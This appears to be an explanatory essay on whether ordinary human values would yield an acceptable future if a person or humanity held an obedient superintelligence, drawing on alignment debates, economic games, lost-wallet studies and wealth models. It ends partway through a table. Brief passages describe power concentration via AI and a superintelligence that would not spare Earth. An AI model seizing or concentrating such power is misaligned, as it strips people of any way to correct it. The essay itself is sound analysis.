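# Would human values be good enough if given superhuman power?

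## What the argument says, and what would count as good enough

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing about the dangers of such a system assumes that its goals would have little to do with what people care about. A smaller body of work, much of it in essays and forum debates, assumes instead that the system shares ordinary human values or obeys an ordinary person. The question is then whether the future would be acceptable even if neither the system nor the person it obeys were morally better than people are now.

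The simplest version of the argument is a thought experiment in which one adult, chosen at random from everyone alive, is given a superintelligent AI that has no rival. The AI is obedient, meaning that it does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values are. The controller need not age, and may think for a thousand years before giving an important order or may give one immediately. Nobody can overthrow the controller, so everyone else has to live with the result.

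Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), expects that most people who owned an obedient superintelligence would treat the rest of humanity well. He defends this view against a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, in *How Risky Would It Be to Make Powerful AI Obey One or a Few People?*, a debate in which each revised his statement in response to the other's over about ten rounds. Herd thinks the owner needs neither a theory of ethics nor a very consistent character. The owner only has to tell the machine to make life better for people, in as much or as little detail as the owner likes, and Herd thinks anyone who wants others to be well even slightly more than they want them to suffer would very likely do that. cousin_it replies that many people in history have had power over others who could not answer back, and that their subjects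 mostly fared badly. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence. They debate it because Herd thinks current AI development will most likely lead to one, controlled by a few people or by many, if the engineering works at all.

### One person, everyone, or a copy

Someone who says human values would be good enough may have any of three arrangements in mind, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

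The thought experiment describes the simplest arrangement, in which one person holds the power and the AI obeys. The outcome then depends on what that person actually orders. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who owns a genie. The genie tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. A small group sharing one AI is a variant of this arrangement. Herd thinks it is safer because averaging the members' wishes would dilute those of one vicious member, provided that the AI left none of them anything to gain from a struggle for control.

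Another arrangement gives the power to humanity as a whole, and somebody then has to settle what humanity wants. Yudkowsky proposed having the machine work out people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated volition is for box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account of the proposal, adds that the machine would act only to the extent that most existing humans, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. Yudkowsky wanted everyone included because he regarded the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anybody else.

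Whose values the machine uses is a separate question from whether it obeys or extrapolates. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (CEV abbreviates Yudkowsky's title) lists extrapolating a single person's values among the possible designs. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that, under this design, the traits people associate with evil, such as those of a dictator or a ruthless executive, do not make someone so poor at reflection that his extrapolated values would be worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current language model. This may be right, but it gives no assurance about what a dictator would order an obedient AI to do before he had done any such reflection.

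In the remaining arrangement, no person is in charge. Engineers reproduce humanlike values in a machine, and the machine acts on them itself. "Humanlike values" means the mix found in ordinary people, which includes loyalty and concern for others along with self-interest and resentment. Yudkowsky distinguished the "human", which is what people are, from the "humane", which is what people, being human, wish they were. He wanted his machine to serve the humane. A machine that copied people faithfully would start out with both their grudges and their wish to outgrow them.

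### Where the question comes from

Interest in whether human values would be good enough grew out of an argument about what happens when a machine gets them slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that any future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system shaping it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals." Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals.

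LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* divides the thesis into two parts. The first is that human values are complex, meaning that no short set of rules or short computer program captures them. The second is that they are fragile, meaning that losing even a small part of them could produce a result most people would find unacceptable. The wiki compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the friend you meant to call.

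In each of Yudkowsky's own examples, one human value is missing. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings of discovery and friendship but does not care whether there is a discovery or a friend, so it settles for the feelings. A third values everything except conscious experience, and keeps making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

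In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes extremal Goodhart, the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that a small error in values could do great damage. Let U be the correct measure of how good an outcome is and V a slightly wrong one. Among the outcomes people ordinarily choose between, U and V are correlated, so anyone who chooses by V also does fairly well by U. A superintelligence looks for the highest V in a vastly larger space of outcomes. If the correlation fails in that larger space, the outcome with the highest V can be expected to score no better on U than one picked at random. Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because a great deal depends on when and why the correlation fails.

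Suppose the engineers succeed and the values come through intact. Yudkowsky's thesis makes human values necessary for a good future, but Carlsmith observes that this leaves open whether they are sufficient, since Stalin's values were human too. The argument about U and V also applies to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live in a pleasant illusion inside a machine, and Yudkowsky counts both futures as worthless. One can answer that such people would come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that hypothesis convenient and so far undefended. Yet he also believes that a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal that nobody shares.

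If slight differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimisation, as the strongest form of the fragility thesis claims, then most people's values are ruinous by most other people's standards, and handing the future to "humanity" settles very little about whether it goes well. But if value can survive differences as large as those between decent people, ordinary human values might be good enough, and so might some imperfect copies of them.

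### The argument in five premises

The optimistic case has no standard formulation. Assembled from the places where people defend it, it runs as follows.

1. Most people have net goodwill: they wish others well more strongly than they wish them ill, by however small a margin.
2. Abundance makes acting on that goodwill nearly free.
3. Secure power and reflection (revising one's values with more knowledge, time and argument) preserve the goodwill or strengthen it.
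4. Whoever gets the power is enough like most people for premise 1 to apply.
5. The resulting future clears the bar for "good enough".

Herd calls someone with net goodwill "basically good", and he applies the term to the vast majority of humans, including most of those whom psychologists would class as psychopaths. He treats the love of power and dominance as a largely separate trait with important effects of its own. He allows that people bear grudges against particular individuals and groups, and claims only that their average goodwill toward everyone is positive. This leaves a gap, because premise 1 would still be true of a ruler who wished humanity well on balance but loathed one people or one religion.

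Premise 2 makes the size of the margin unimportant. Most people do little for strangers today, and the optimist thinks this is because helping requires them to give something up. If it didn't, even a faint preference for other people's happiness would be enough to act on. cousin_it doubts that helping will ever stop requiring sacrifice, because competition can use up any amount of resources, and a ruler who won't use them to compete loses to one who will. He grants that a single ruler without rivals might escape this. The premise is therefore most plausible when one person rules, which is also the arrangement that most people find frightening.

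The word "or" in premise 3 joins two arguments of different strength. In his main statement, Herd says that secure power "purifies", meaning that a mildly kind person with nothing left to fear will grow kinder. Answering a critic, he falls back on a weaker claim, which requires only that people do not get worse. He says nobody's values need to change, because average human values backed by great power and intelligence would already produce good things.

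If the person given power were chosen at random, premise 4 would probably hold. Herd guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are plainly sadistic toward most other beings. But power won't be assigned at random. Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power, and he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent for the individuals most likely to gain control. If humanity as a whole holds the power, the premise is true almost by definition, and the difficulty is combining billions of conflicting wishes. For the copied machine, the premise becomes an engineering claim that the copy is faithful.

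Defenders offer historical trends as evidence for premises 1 and 3. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that humanity's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he recalled how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. If people have become kinder as they grew safer and better informed, perhaps they started with some goodwill, and perhaps more safety and information would bring out more of it. cousin_it treats the same history as an upper bound on how good people are by nature. He thinks the bound is low, arguing that people who were truly good by nature would not tolerate so much easily preventable homelessness. Neither reading affects premise 4, because a fall in violence or the end of slavery doesn't indicate who will own the machine.

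An argument with five premises can be weak overall even if each premise is plausible. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent. *Should We Expect the Future to Be Good?* examines a related argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which it breaks into three premises. It ends in deep uncertainty, by which it means that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good.

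### Three bars

Premise 5 means nothing until someone says where the bar is, and people who disagree about human values are often using different ones.

The lowest bar is a future better than human extinction, or better than one run on alien values, meaning goals with no particular connection to what humans care about. Carlsmith's remark about paperclips and the essay on Putin both concern this bar. A human ruler could still fail it, because some outcomes are worse than extinction. A sadist with a superintelligence could cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, which is called an s-risk.

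An acceptable future is one in which nearly everyone alive lives well and few suffer at the hands of others, even if that future falls far short of what was possible. Net goodwill alone does not guarantee this. A ruler who is generous to most of humanity but merciless to a tenth of it may have goodwill on balance, but the future he creates would not be acceptable.

A near-best future achieves most of the value that was possible. Nate Soares's *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far from Sufficient* has a category of this kind, "Strong Utopia", for futures that realise at least 95 percent of their potential value. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), is about how hard it is to reach such a future, and also discusses "common-sense utopia".

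The gap between the upper two bars can be enormous. Suppose the owner of the obedient AI gives all eight billion people long, healthy and prosperous lives on Earth, but forbids anyone ever to settle elsewhere. Nearly everyone alive lives well, so the future is acceptable. But if value is proportional to the number of good lives, and the rest of the reachable universe could have held a million times as many, this future achieves about a millionth of what was possible. Herd's own forecasts range from a future locked into traditional values, with everyone happy, to one close to the best available. Two people could therefore agree with him about everything the ruler would do and still disagree about whether it was good enough.

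## How common everyday kindness is, and how it is measured

Premise 1 of the optimistic case is that most people have net goodwill, which researchers can test on people alive now. We can treat goodwill as a weight, w, which is how much you value a stranger's benefit relative to an equal benefit to yourself. Suppose you can give up something worth c to you so that a stranger gains something worth b to them. If nothing else moves you, you help when w × b is greater than c, or equivalently when w is greater than c/b. Any w above 0 counts as net goodwill. A completely selfish person has a w of 0, someone who treats a stranger's interests as equal to their own has a w of 1, and someone who wants strangers to suffer has a negative w.

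A refusal to help is therefore weak evidence about premise 1. If giving a stranger $10 costs you $10, you will keep the money at any w below 1, even though a person with a w of 0.9 would be extraordinarily kind. The informative cases are those in which helping takes very little money or effort, greatly benefits the recipient, and earns the helper no thanks or reputation.

### Giving money away in the laboratory

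Economists most often measure generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter pairs two people who never meet and gives one of them, the dictator, a sum of money. The dictator decides how much to pass to the other player, who has no say. They play once, so the recipient can neither repay a gift nor punish a refusal. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, 64 percent of dictators gave something, and the average gift across all dictators was 28.3 percent of the money.

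Taken at face value, this is an implausible amount of goodwill. Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar, so even a small gift implies a w of about 1 toward someone they will never meet. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, asked why students who give cash to anonymous strangers in laboratories so rarely do so elsewhere, and suspected that the design was pushing them to give.

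He tested this on undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to divide. Some dictators could only give, as in the ordinary game. Others could also take up to $1 from their partner, and others up to $5. A last group could also take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

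| Version of List's game | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| May take up to $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| May take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| May take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

A fixed concern for the other player cannot explain these results. Someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when the experimenter adds an option to take money, because the gift does the other player as much good as before. List's explanation is that players infer what is expected of them from the available options. Giving nothing is the meanest choice when dictators can only give, but it looks quite decent when they could take $5.

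Nicholas Bardsley had earlier found the same effect with dictators who could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Engel's meta-analysis, however, found no statistically significant effect from the option to take. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to reproduce published findings, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the meta-analysis and found a large, statistically significant effect, while confirming Engel's other results.

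List's players were not simply selfish, though. When both sides had earned their money, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken their partner's $5 without penalty. Other experiments also suggest that people mind taking more than they enjoy giving. Restraint seems to be more reliable than generosity. That is somewhat reassuring about a powerful person with no particular reason to interfere with others, but it does not establish the optimist's premise 1.

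All these players knew they were in a study. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban describes a dictator game that Winking and Mizer staged in Las Vegas without telling the participants. One actor stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. Another approached someone waiting there alone, said he was late for his ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in leftover casino chips. He told some people that they could split the chips with the man on the phone however they wanted. None of the 60 people gave him any. If 5 percent of such people were inclined to share, a group of 60 would include no sharers less than one time in twenty.

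Kurzban thinks that if this measurement is fair, people give in laboratories only because they know they are in an experiment, though he warns against making too much of one study. Guido Biele, in a comment at Decision Science News (2013), objected that it isn't fair, because laboratory players know that the recipient also turned up for the experiment, whereas the man on the phone was just standing there. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Are all dictator game results artifacts* added that many people dislike starting a conversation with a stranger. One proposed a better test, in which two people ask for the chips and the actor gives them all to one.

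These objections seem right about why the figure was zero rather than just low. But the people whom the actor invited to split the chips had been told about the other man, and they kept everything too. Another comparison is also evidence against treating the laboratory figures as a measure of character. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking ran several economic games with the Tsimane, who forage and farm on a small scale in lowland Bolivia, and then looked at how the same community behaved in daily life. Giving in the games did not correlate robustly with sharing food, contributing labour or contributing to a feast.

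Dictator games probably show that most people will do what seems decent in their situation. The owner of a superintelligence would have no customs to follow, and could certainly take from other people.

### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) is the best field test of the kind premise 1 calls for. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant said he had found the wallet on the street, then left in a hurry. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded who emailed the owner within 100 days.

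People reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. The reporting rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and it was not significantly lower in any country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding $94.15. There, people reported 46 percent of the wallets without money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one.

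Fear of being caught does not seem to explain the pattern. The effect of money did not depend meaningfully on whether the building had security cameras or other people were nearby, or, in the United States, on how strict the state's lost-property law was. The wallets the team collected still contained over 98 percent of their money, so people were not offering to return wallets and then keeping the cash. People surveyed in the three countries did not expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

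Cohn and colleagues explain the returns by two motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to think of oneself as a thief. To separate them, they left the key out of some wallets that contained money. The key is valuable to the owner but useless to whoever has the wallet, so any difference it makes should come from concern for the owner. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it. The survey supports the other motive, because respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while the key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

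In the formula, the key raises b without changing c, so it should increase returns only if concern for strangers is, on balance, positive. If ill will had been the more common motive, adding the key would have made people less likely to write. This tests premise 1 more directly than any dictator game does.

The money effect is weaker evidence for the premise, although it made the study famous. Someone who returns $94 to avoid feeling like a thief may not care about the owner at all. That motive protects people only from acts that feel like theft to the person doing them, and rulers have usually described what they take as something other than theft.

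Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that the person handing in the wallet had apparently just decided not to keep it, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. The employees were also at work, where handling lost property was arguably part of their job. Both circumstances could raise the overall return rate, but neither obviously explains why the key mattered.

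Cohn and colleagues also collected evidence on how kind people expect others to be. They asked 299 people to predict the experiment's return rates in the United States and offered a bonus for accuracy. On average they predicted 73 percent for the empty wallet, 65 percent for the one with $13.45 and 55 percent for the one with $94.15. A sample of 279 leading academic economists predicted 69, 69 and 66 percent. Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted that returns would rise with the amount of money.

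The public's predictions only partly support Cohn's conclusion, quoted by the University of Zurich, that we wrongly assume other people are selfish. People expected 73 percent of empty wallets to be returned, but the actual figure across the three countries was 46 percent. Averaged over the three amounts of money, they predicted a return rate of 64 percent, and the actual rate was 60 percent. The predictions and the returns do not cover exactly the same countries, but they suggest that people misjudged others' motives more than how often others behave well. *Social prediction errors in assisting strangers* (2025) concerns related mistakes, in which people who give or seek help misjudge how the other person will respond.

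### Fights in the street and knives in the kitchen

Stepping into a fight is riskier than emailing someone to return a wallet, so it offers some evidence about whether people are kind when they might get hurt. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Coders counted a bystander as intervening if he or she tried to calm the conflict, such as by gesturing for peace, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

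Earlier researchers had reported bystander intervention rates from 11 to 74 percent, mostly using police files or observers in bars. Philpot and colleagues think those methods miss a lot, and video is surely better than an observer's memory of a brawl. Their recordings came from nightlife and business districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The recordings had no sound, so the researchers couldn't count spoken appeals.

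The 90.9 percent figure measures how often at least one bystander helped. The average recording showed 16.29 bystanders, and the coders counted 3.76 of them, or about 23 percent, as intervening. The individual rate hardly matters to the victim, because one helper may be enough, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by a factor of 1.1. But if one person ruled the world, the individual rate would be the relevant one, because nobody else could step in. That rate may understate how often those people would help if they were alone. In half a century of experiments on the bystander effect, individuals have been less likely to help when others are present, since each can leave it to someone else.

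People who step in also face a low risk of being attacked, according to the title of a follow-up study of security-camera footage by Liebst and colleagues (2020), which is listed by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP).

In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) studied small requests, such as passing a knife or taking a pot off the fire. They filmed about 41 hours of everyday life among more than 350 people, covering eight languages on five continents. Somebody asked for help, or visibly needed it, about once every two minutes. The other person helped 752 times (79 percent), declined 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. People who declined usually gave a reason, while those who helped mostly did so without speaking.

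Relatives were no more helpful than others, but the others were friends and neighbours. Rossi and colleagues note that people make such decisions repeatedly and in front of others, and that these decisions affect their reputation. The result shows that help is close to automatic when it requires almost no sacrifice and the helper has to go on living with the person who asked. Abundance might make helping just as easy for a ruler with a superintelligence, but it would not make the ruler depend on other people's opinions.

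### Outsiders, and people who cannot complain

Nobody in these studies gave up very much, and the largest sum at stake was under $100. Optimists can reasonably discount the low stakes, because under premise 2 a ruler would also give up little by being kind. A more serious problem is that the person in need was nearly always in the same room, street or city as the helper.

Parochial altruism is generosity confined to one's own group, and it may come with indifference or hostility to everyone else. A parochial altruist could do well on every measurement described so far. Rossi and colleagues filmed no interactions between strangers. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone present except the two original antagonists as a bystander, so the helpers could include friends of the people fighting. They also cite several studies reporting a robust link between helping a victim and belonging to the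 same group. The wallets contained common local names and grocery lists in the local language so that the owner would seem to be a resident.

Differences between countries hint that the boundary between one's own group and outsiders matters. Average return rates for lost wallets ranged from 14 to 76 percent, and differences in national wealth did not explain most of this variation. Cohn and colleagues found higher rates where cultural values emphasise moral norms that extend beyond one's own group. But the 40 countries differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't establish the cause. A stronger test would keep the wallet the same and put the name of a foreigner, or of a member of a disliked minority, on the business cards.

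In premise 1, a person therefore has many values of w, one for each kind of stranger. The ruler who has goodwill on balance but is merciless to a tenth of humanity might have a w of −0.05 toward that tenth and 0.05 toward everyone else, which averages 0.04. Both feelings are too faint to make much difference in ordinary life, because nearly everything he might do for or to a stranger would require him to give up more than it is worth to him, but he acts on both once power lets him do so while giving up almost nothing.

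The subjects of such a ruler also could not punish unfair treatment. The ultimatum game differs from the dictator game in that the recipient may reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. In a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, people offered an average of 40 percent of the money in the ultimatum game, compared with the 28 percent that Engel found dictators gave. Fear of rejection presumably explains much of the difference. The lost wallet results are more reassuring, because people wrote to the owner more often when he stood to lose more, even though he had no idea who had the wallet and no way to complain.

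### How much weight on a stranger

No single value of w fits all of this evidence. Many people in dictator games behave as though a stranger's dollar matters to them as much as their own, but take most of the stranger's money when the rules allow it. The formula leaves out custom, self-image and embarrassment, which appear to account for much of this behavior.

The wallets without money give a rough idea of the size of w, the weight a person gives a stranger's welfare relative to their own. Suppose, for illustration, that writing the email is $2 worth of trouble and that getting the key back is worth $40 to the owner. A person moved only by concern for the owner would then write if their w were above 0.05. About 40 percent of people wrote. The other 60 percent might have a w of 0.04, which would still count as net goodwill, or they might have been busy, or they might not care about strangers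 at all.

The measurements suggest that people, on average, care a little about the welfare of strangers from their own society. They are compatible with most people caring at least a little, and the key experiment makes it hard to believe that ill will is more common than goodwill. But they do not show that most people care about most of humanity, and neither does the 91 percent figure from the street fights.

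These experiments also cannot easily distinguish faint kindness from faint cruelty. A person who would slightly enjoy a stranger's misfortune, but not enough to act on it, keeps the chips and ignores the wallet, just as a mildly kind but lazy person does. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to let people hurt someone with no effort and nothing to gain, and none of these did. The difference hardly shows in everyday life, but if abundance really does make small preferences decisive, it would matter more than anything the dictator game has measured.

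## Whether great wealth makes a little goodwill sufficient

Premise 2 of the optimistic case relies on people's selfish preferences eventually being satisfied, so that even a small preference for helping others decides how they use the rest of their wealth. A meal matters a great deal to someone who is hungry and hardly at all to someone who has just eaten. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar you spend on yourself does less for you than the one before. Helping strangers is different, because after you have helped one there is usually another in equal need. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, the research group behind *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that this is a good reason to expect people to spend a larger share of their money on others as they get richer, but doubt that it is a good reason to expect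 them to spend most of it that way.

### Three rulers with a trillion dollars

Suppose a ruler has R dollars, spends c on himself and gives g to others, so that c + g = R. How much he gives depends on how the value he places on an extra dollar of c or g changes as each amount grows.

Suppose the first ruler's satisfaction is ln c + a × g, where ln is the natural logarithm, c is the number of dollars he spends on himself, and g is the number he gives away. Each extra dollar he spends on himself adds 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, while each dollar he gives away adds the same small amount, a. He therefore spends on himself until 1/c falls to a, at c = 1/a, and gives away the rest. If a is one millionth and his total wealth, R, is a trillion dollars, he keeps $1 million and gives away the other $999,999 million. If a were a thousand times smaller, he would keep $1 billion and still give away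 99.9 percent.

On an ordinary income, the same man would look completely selfish. With $50,000 to spend, he values another dollar for himself 20 times as much as a dollar given away, so he gives nothing, and he won't start giving until he is spending $1 million on himself. This makes the optimists' claim hard to check, because until he became very rich he would behave exactly like someone whose a is zero.

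The second ruler's satisfaction is ln c + w × ln g, where c is what he keeps, g is what he gives away, and w is the weight he puts on other people's benefit. That benefit also grows more slowly the more he gives. He does best when g = w × c, so however rich he is, he gives away a share of w/(1 + w), or about 1 percent if w is 0.01. Out of a trillion dollars he gives $9.9 billion, little more than a dollar for each person alive. Out of a fortune a million times larger, he gives each person more than a million dollars.

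The third ruler's selfish satisfaction is linear, meaning that the billionth dollar he spends on himself pleases him as much as the first. If each of those dollars also pleases him more than a dollar given to others, he gives nothing, however large R is. He also gives nothing if most of his wants are quickly satisfied but one is linear and outweighs his concern for others, because he spends on that one everything the first ruler would have given away.

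### Which wants run out

The benefit a person gets from food, housing, medicine and comfort grows with the logarithm of wealth, or more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several wants that might never be satisfied. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might collect galaxies, or want more and more shrines to his own image while knowing that they benefit nobody else.

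The desire for rank is a more familiar example. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival has. No amount of wealth could satisfy two such people. A sole ruler already outranks everyone, so rank alone gives him little reason to hoard. But if he enjoys the size of the gap, he has a reason to keep everyone else poor.

Hatred may be insatiable too. Suppose the first ruler gets more satisfaction from a dollar spent tormenting a people he loathes than from a dollar spent helping anyone. Once he is comfortable, he spends the rest of his trillion on tormenting them. As wealth grows, more of it goes to whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied, and that desire need not be a kind one.

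Some concern for others is also linear, such as wanting as many happy lives as possible. But someone who only wants the people now alive to be comfortable can be satisfied, for $4 quadrillion if comfort means $500,000 each. If a ruler had far more than that, this modest kindness would be enough to meet the material part of an acceptable future.

Much also depends on whether a person's concern for each individual adds up across everyone. The lost-wallet results were compatible with people valuing a stranger's benefit at roughly a twentieth of their own. If a ruler felt that separately about each of eight billion people, his total w in the second ruler's formula would be 400 million, and he would keep $2,500 of his trillion. A total w of 0.01, by contrast, means caring about each person about a trillionth as much as about oneself. People seem to behave more like the second case. Forethought's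 *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, observes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar very rarely give more as a result. They appear to set aside a fixed share for good causes, regardless of how much good it does.

### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires are the closest available test case, since most can already buy whatever they could personally use. MacAskill and Moorhouse put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at their assumed real return of 5 percent. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not much increase the share people give.

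The $50 billion is a rough estimate. *Convergence and Compromise* reports in a footnote that people with more than $30 million in assets gave about $190 billion in 2022, and that billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires also did a quarter of the giving, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion. The paper adds in its footnotes that most billionaires probably reinvest the bulk of their income, so gifts may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend.

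That last figure may be worse for the optimist, even though it looks more favorable. If billionaires were spending the money on themselves, the optimist could say that they had not yet satisfied their selfish wants. Instead they leave most of it invested, which suggests that they have little left to buy for themselves, much as premise 2 predicts, but have not turned to giving. Some of them like running a company or outranking other billionaires. Others may be saving to give later, in which case a single year's gifts understate their generosity.

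Bill Gates is one of the late givers. In 2025 he announced that his foundation would spend $200 billion over two decades and close by 2045 (McKey 2025, *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*). Many other rich people promised through the Giving Pledge in 2010 to donate most of their fortunes, but two philanthropy advisers writing in Fortune (2026) call the follow-through underwhelming. They blame a shortage of good ways to give away large sums, which a superintelligent adviser could presumably fix. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that in two earlier periods when Americans made great fortunes, giving by the wealthy stayed flat at around 1 or 1.5 percent a year despite public campaigns to raise it.

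On the whole, billionaires resemble the second ruler more than the first, with a few exceptions in both directions. The sample is biased, because anyone who gives nearly everything away stops being a billionaire. No billionaire has been rich enough for their behavior to rule out a very small value of a.

### "They will give us 1 percent"

Herd argues that if machines make the economy grow exponentially, spending even 1 percent of it on giving people what they want would provide more material well-being than humanity has ever had. Once the economy is more than a hundred times its present size, 1 percent of it would be larger than today's entire economy.

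*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a similar case, in which American billionaires spend 1 percent of their wealth on people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, to about 70,000 times its current size, before that 1 percent could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If it doubled every six months, this would take eight years. Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, jokes that even if a few oligarchs own everything, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst you can expect is a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. One generous owner among several may be enough, but a sole owner would have to be generous himself.

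cousin_it's answer is again that competition would use up the surplus. Herd replies that rivals can't pile up weapons forever without using them, so the intense period should be short and end in something stable.

Giving away 1 percent of his gains handicaps a ruler more in a long or close contest. Suppose two rulers start with equal wealth, and each would double it every year if he reinvested all his gains. One does, and the other gives away 1 percent of his gains each year. After ten years the generous ruler is still 95 percent as rich as his rival, and after a hundred years he is 61 percent as rich. He could probably give this much and still compete in a short contest, but not in an endless one, or in a war so close that 1 percent decides it. cousin_it's objection is therefore serious if several rulers compete for a long time.

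His other reply also applies to a sole ruler. He points out that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, and that this did not protect them. A ruler with wealth to spare might spend it on new creatures he likes better than us. Alexander grants in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that cheap AI labour would remove a major pressure on states to work for their citizens' good, though he thinks a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might still let the poor live like kings.

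Someone who could easily spare something may still not give it. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which is about machines rather than human rulers. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he won't send you that money. The comparison is a little unfair to human rulers, because Arnault would run out of money if he sent that sum to everyone on Earth. A ruler with a superintelligence could look after everyone and hardly notice, but only if he wanted to.

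### Why people who care a little may still do nothing

The preventable homelessness that cousin_it cites also counts against premise 2, since people in rich countries could end much of it cheaply. One answer is that they can't coordinate. Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines nobles who are vastly richer than the peasants and care very little about them. Say there are 1,000 nobles, and each values a dollar that reaches the peasants at one cent. No noble will give alone, because he would lose a dollar for a cent's worth of satisfaction. But if a tax takes a dollar from each of them, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble. All the nobles could sensibly vote for the tax while giving nothing to charity. A comment under *Moral public goods* applies this to homelessness, arguing that $100 from everyone who cares would solve the problem, but nobody gives it because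 each expects the others not to.

Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) note that it gets worse as more people share the benefit. Chung (2025) describes the same problem among altruists, who give less when many others care about the same cause. This explains stingy private charity quite well, but it explains homelessness less well. Rich democracies already have taxes, and voters could demand that governments use them to address homelessness, so part of cousin_it's point still holds.

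A moral public good is something, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, that many people want for moral reasons whether or not they benefit from it. Davidson and his co-authors think that paying for such goods jointly could make faint goodwill enough even among people with linear selfish wants. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as something everyone likes, such as a civilisation of flourishing people. Acting separately, they all fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves. If they all agree to create the thing everyone likes instead, each gets a million times as much of something he values a thousandth as much, so he is a thousand times better off by his own standards.

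In another example, $100 trillion belongs either to one person or to ten billion people in equal shares. Everyone has the same preferences. Their desire for basic comforts is soon satisfied. Their desire for copies of themselves and their concern for the shared good are both linear, but the concern for the shared good is five billion times weaker.

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
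|---|---|---|---|
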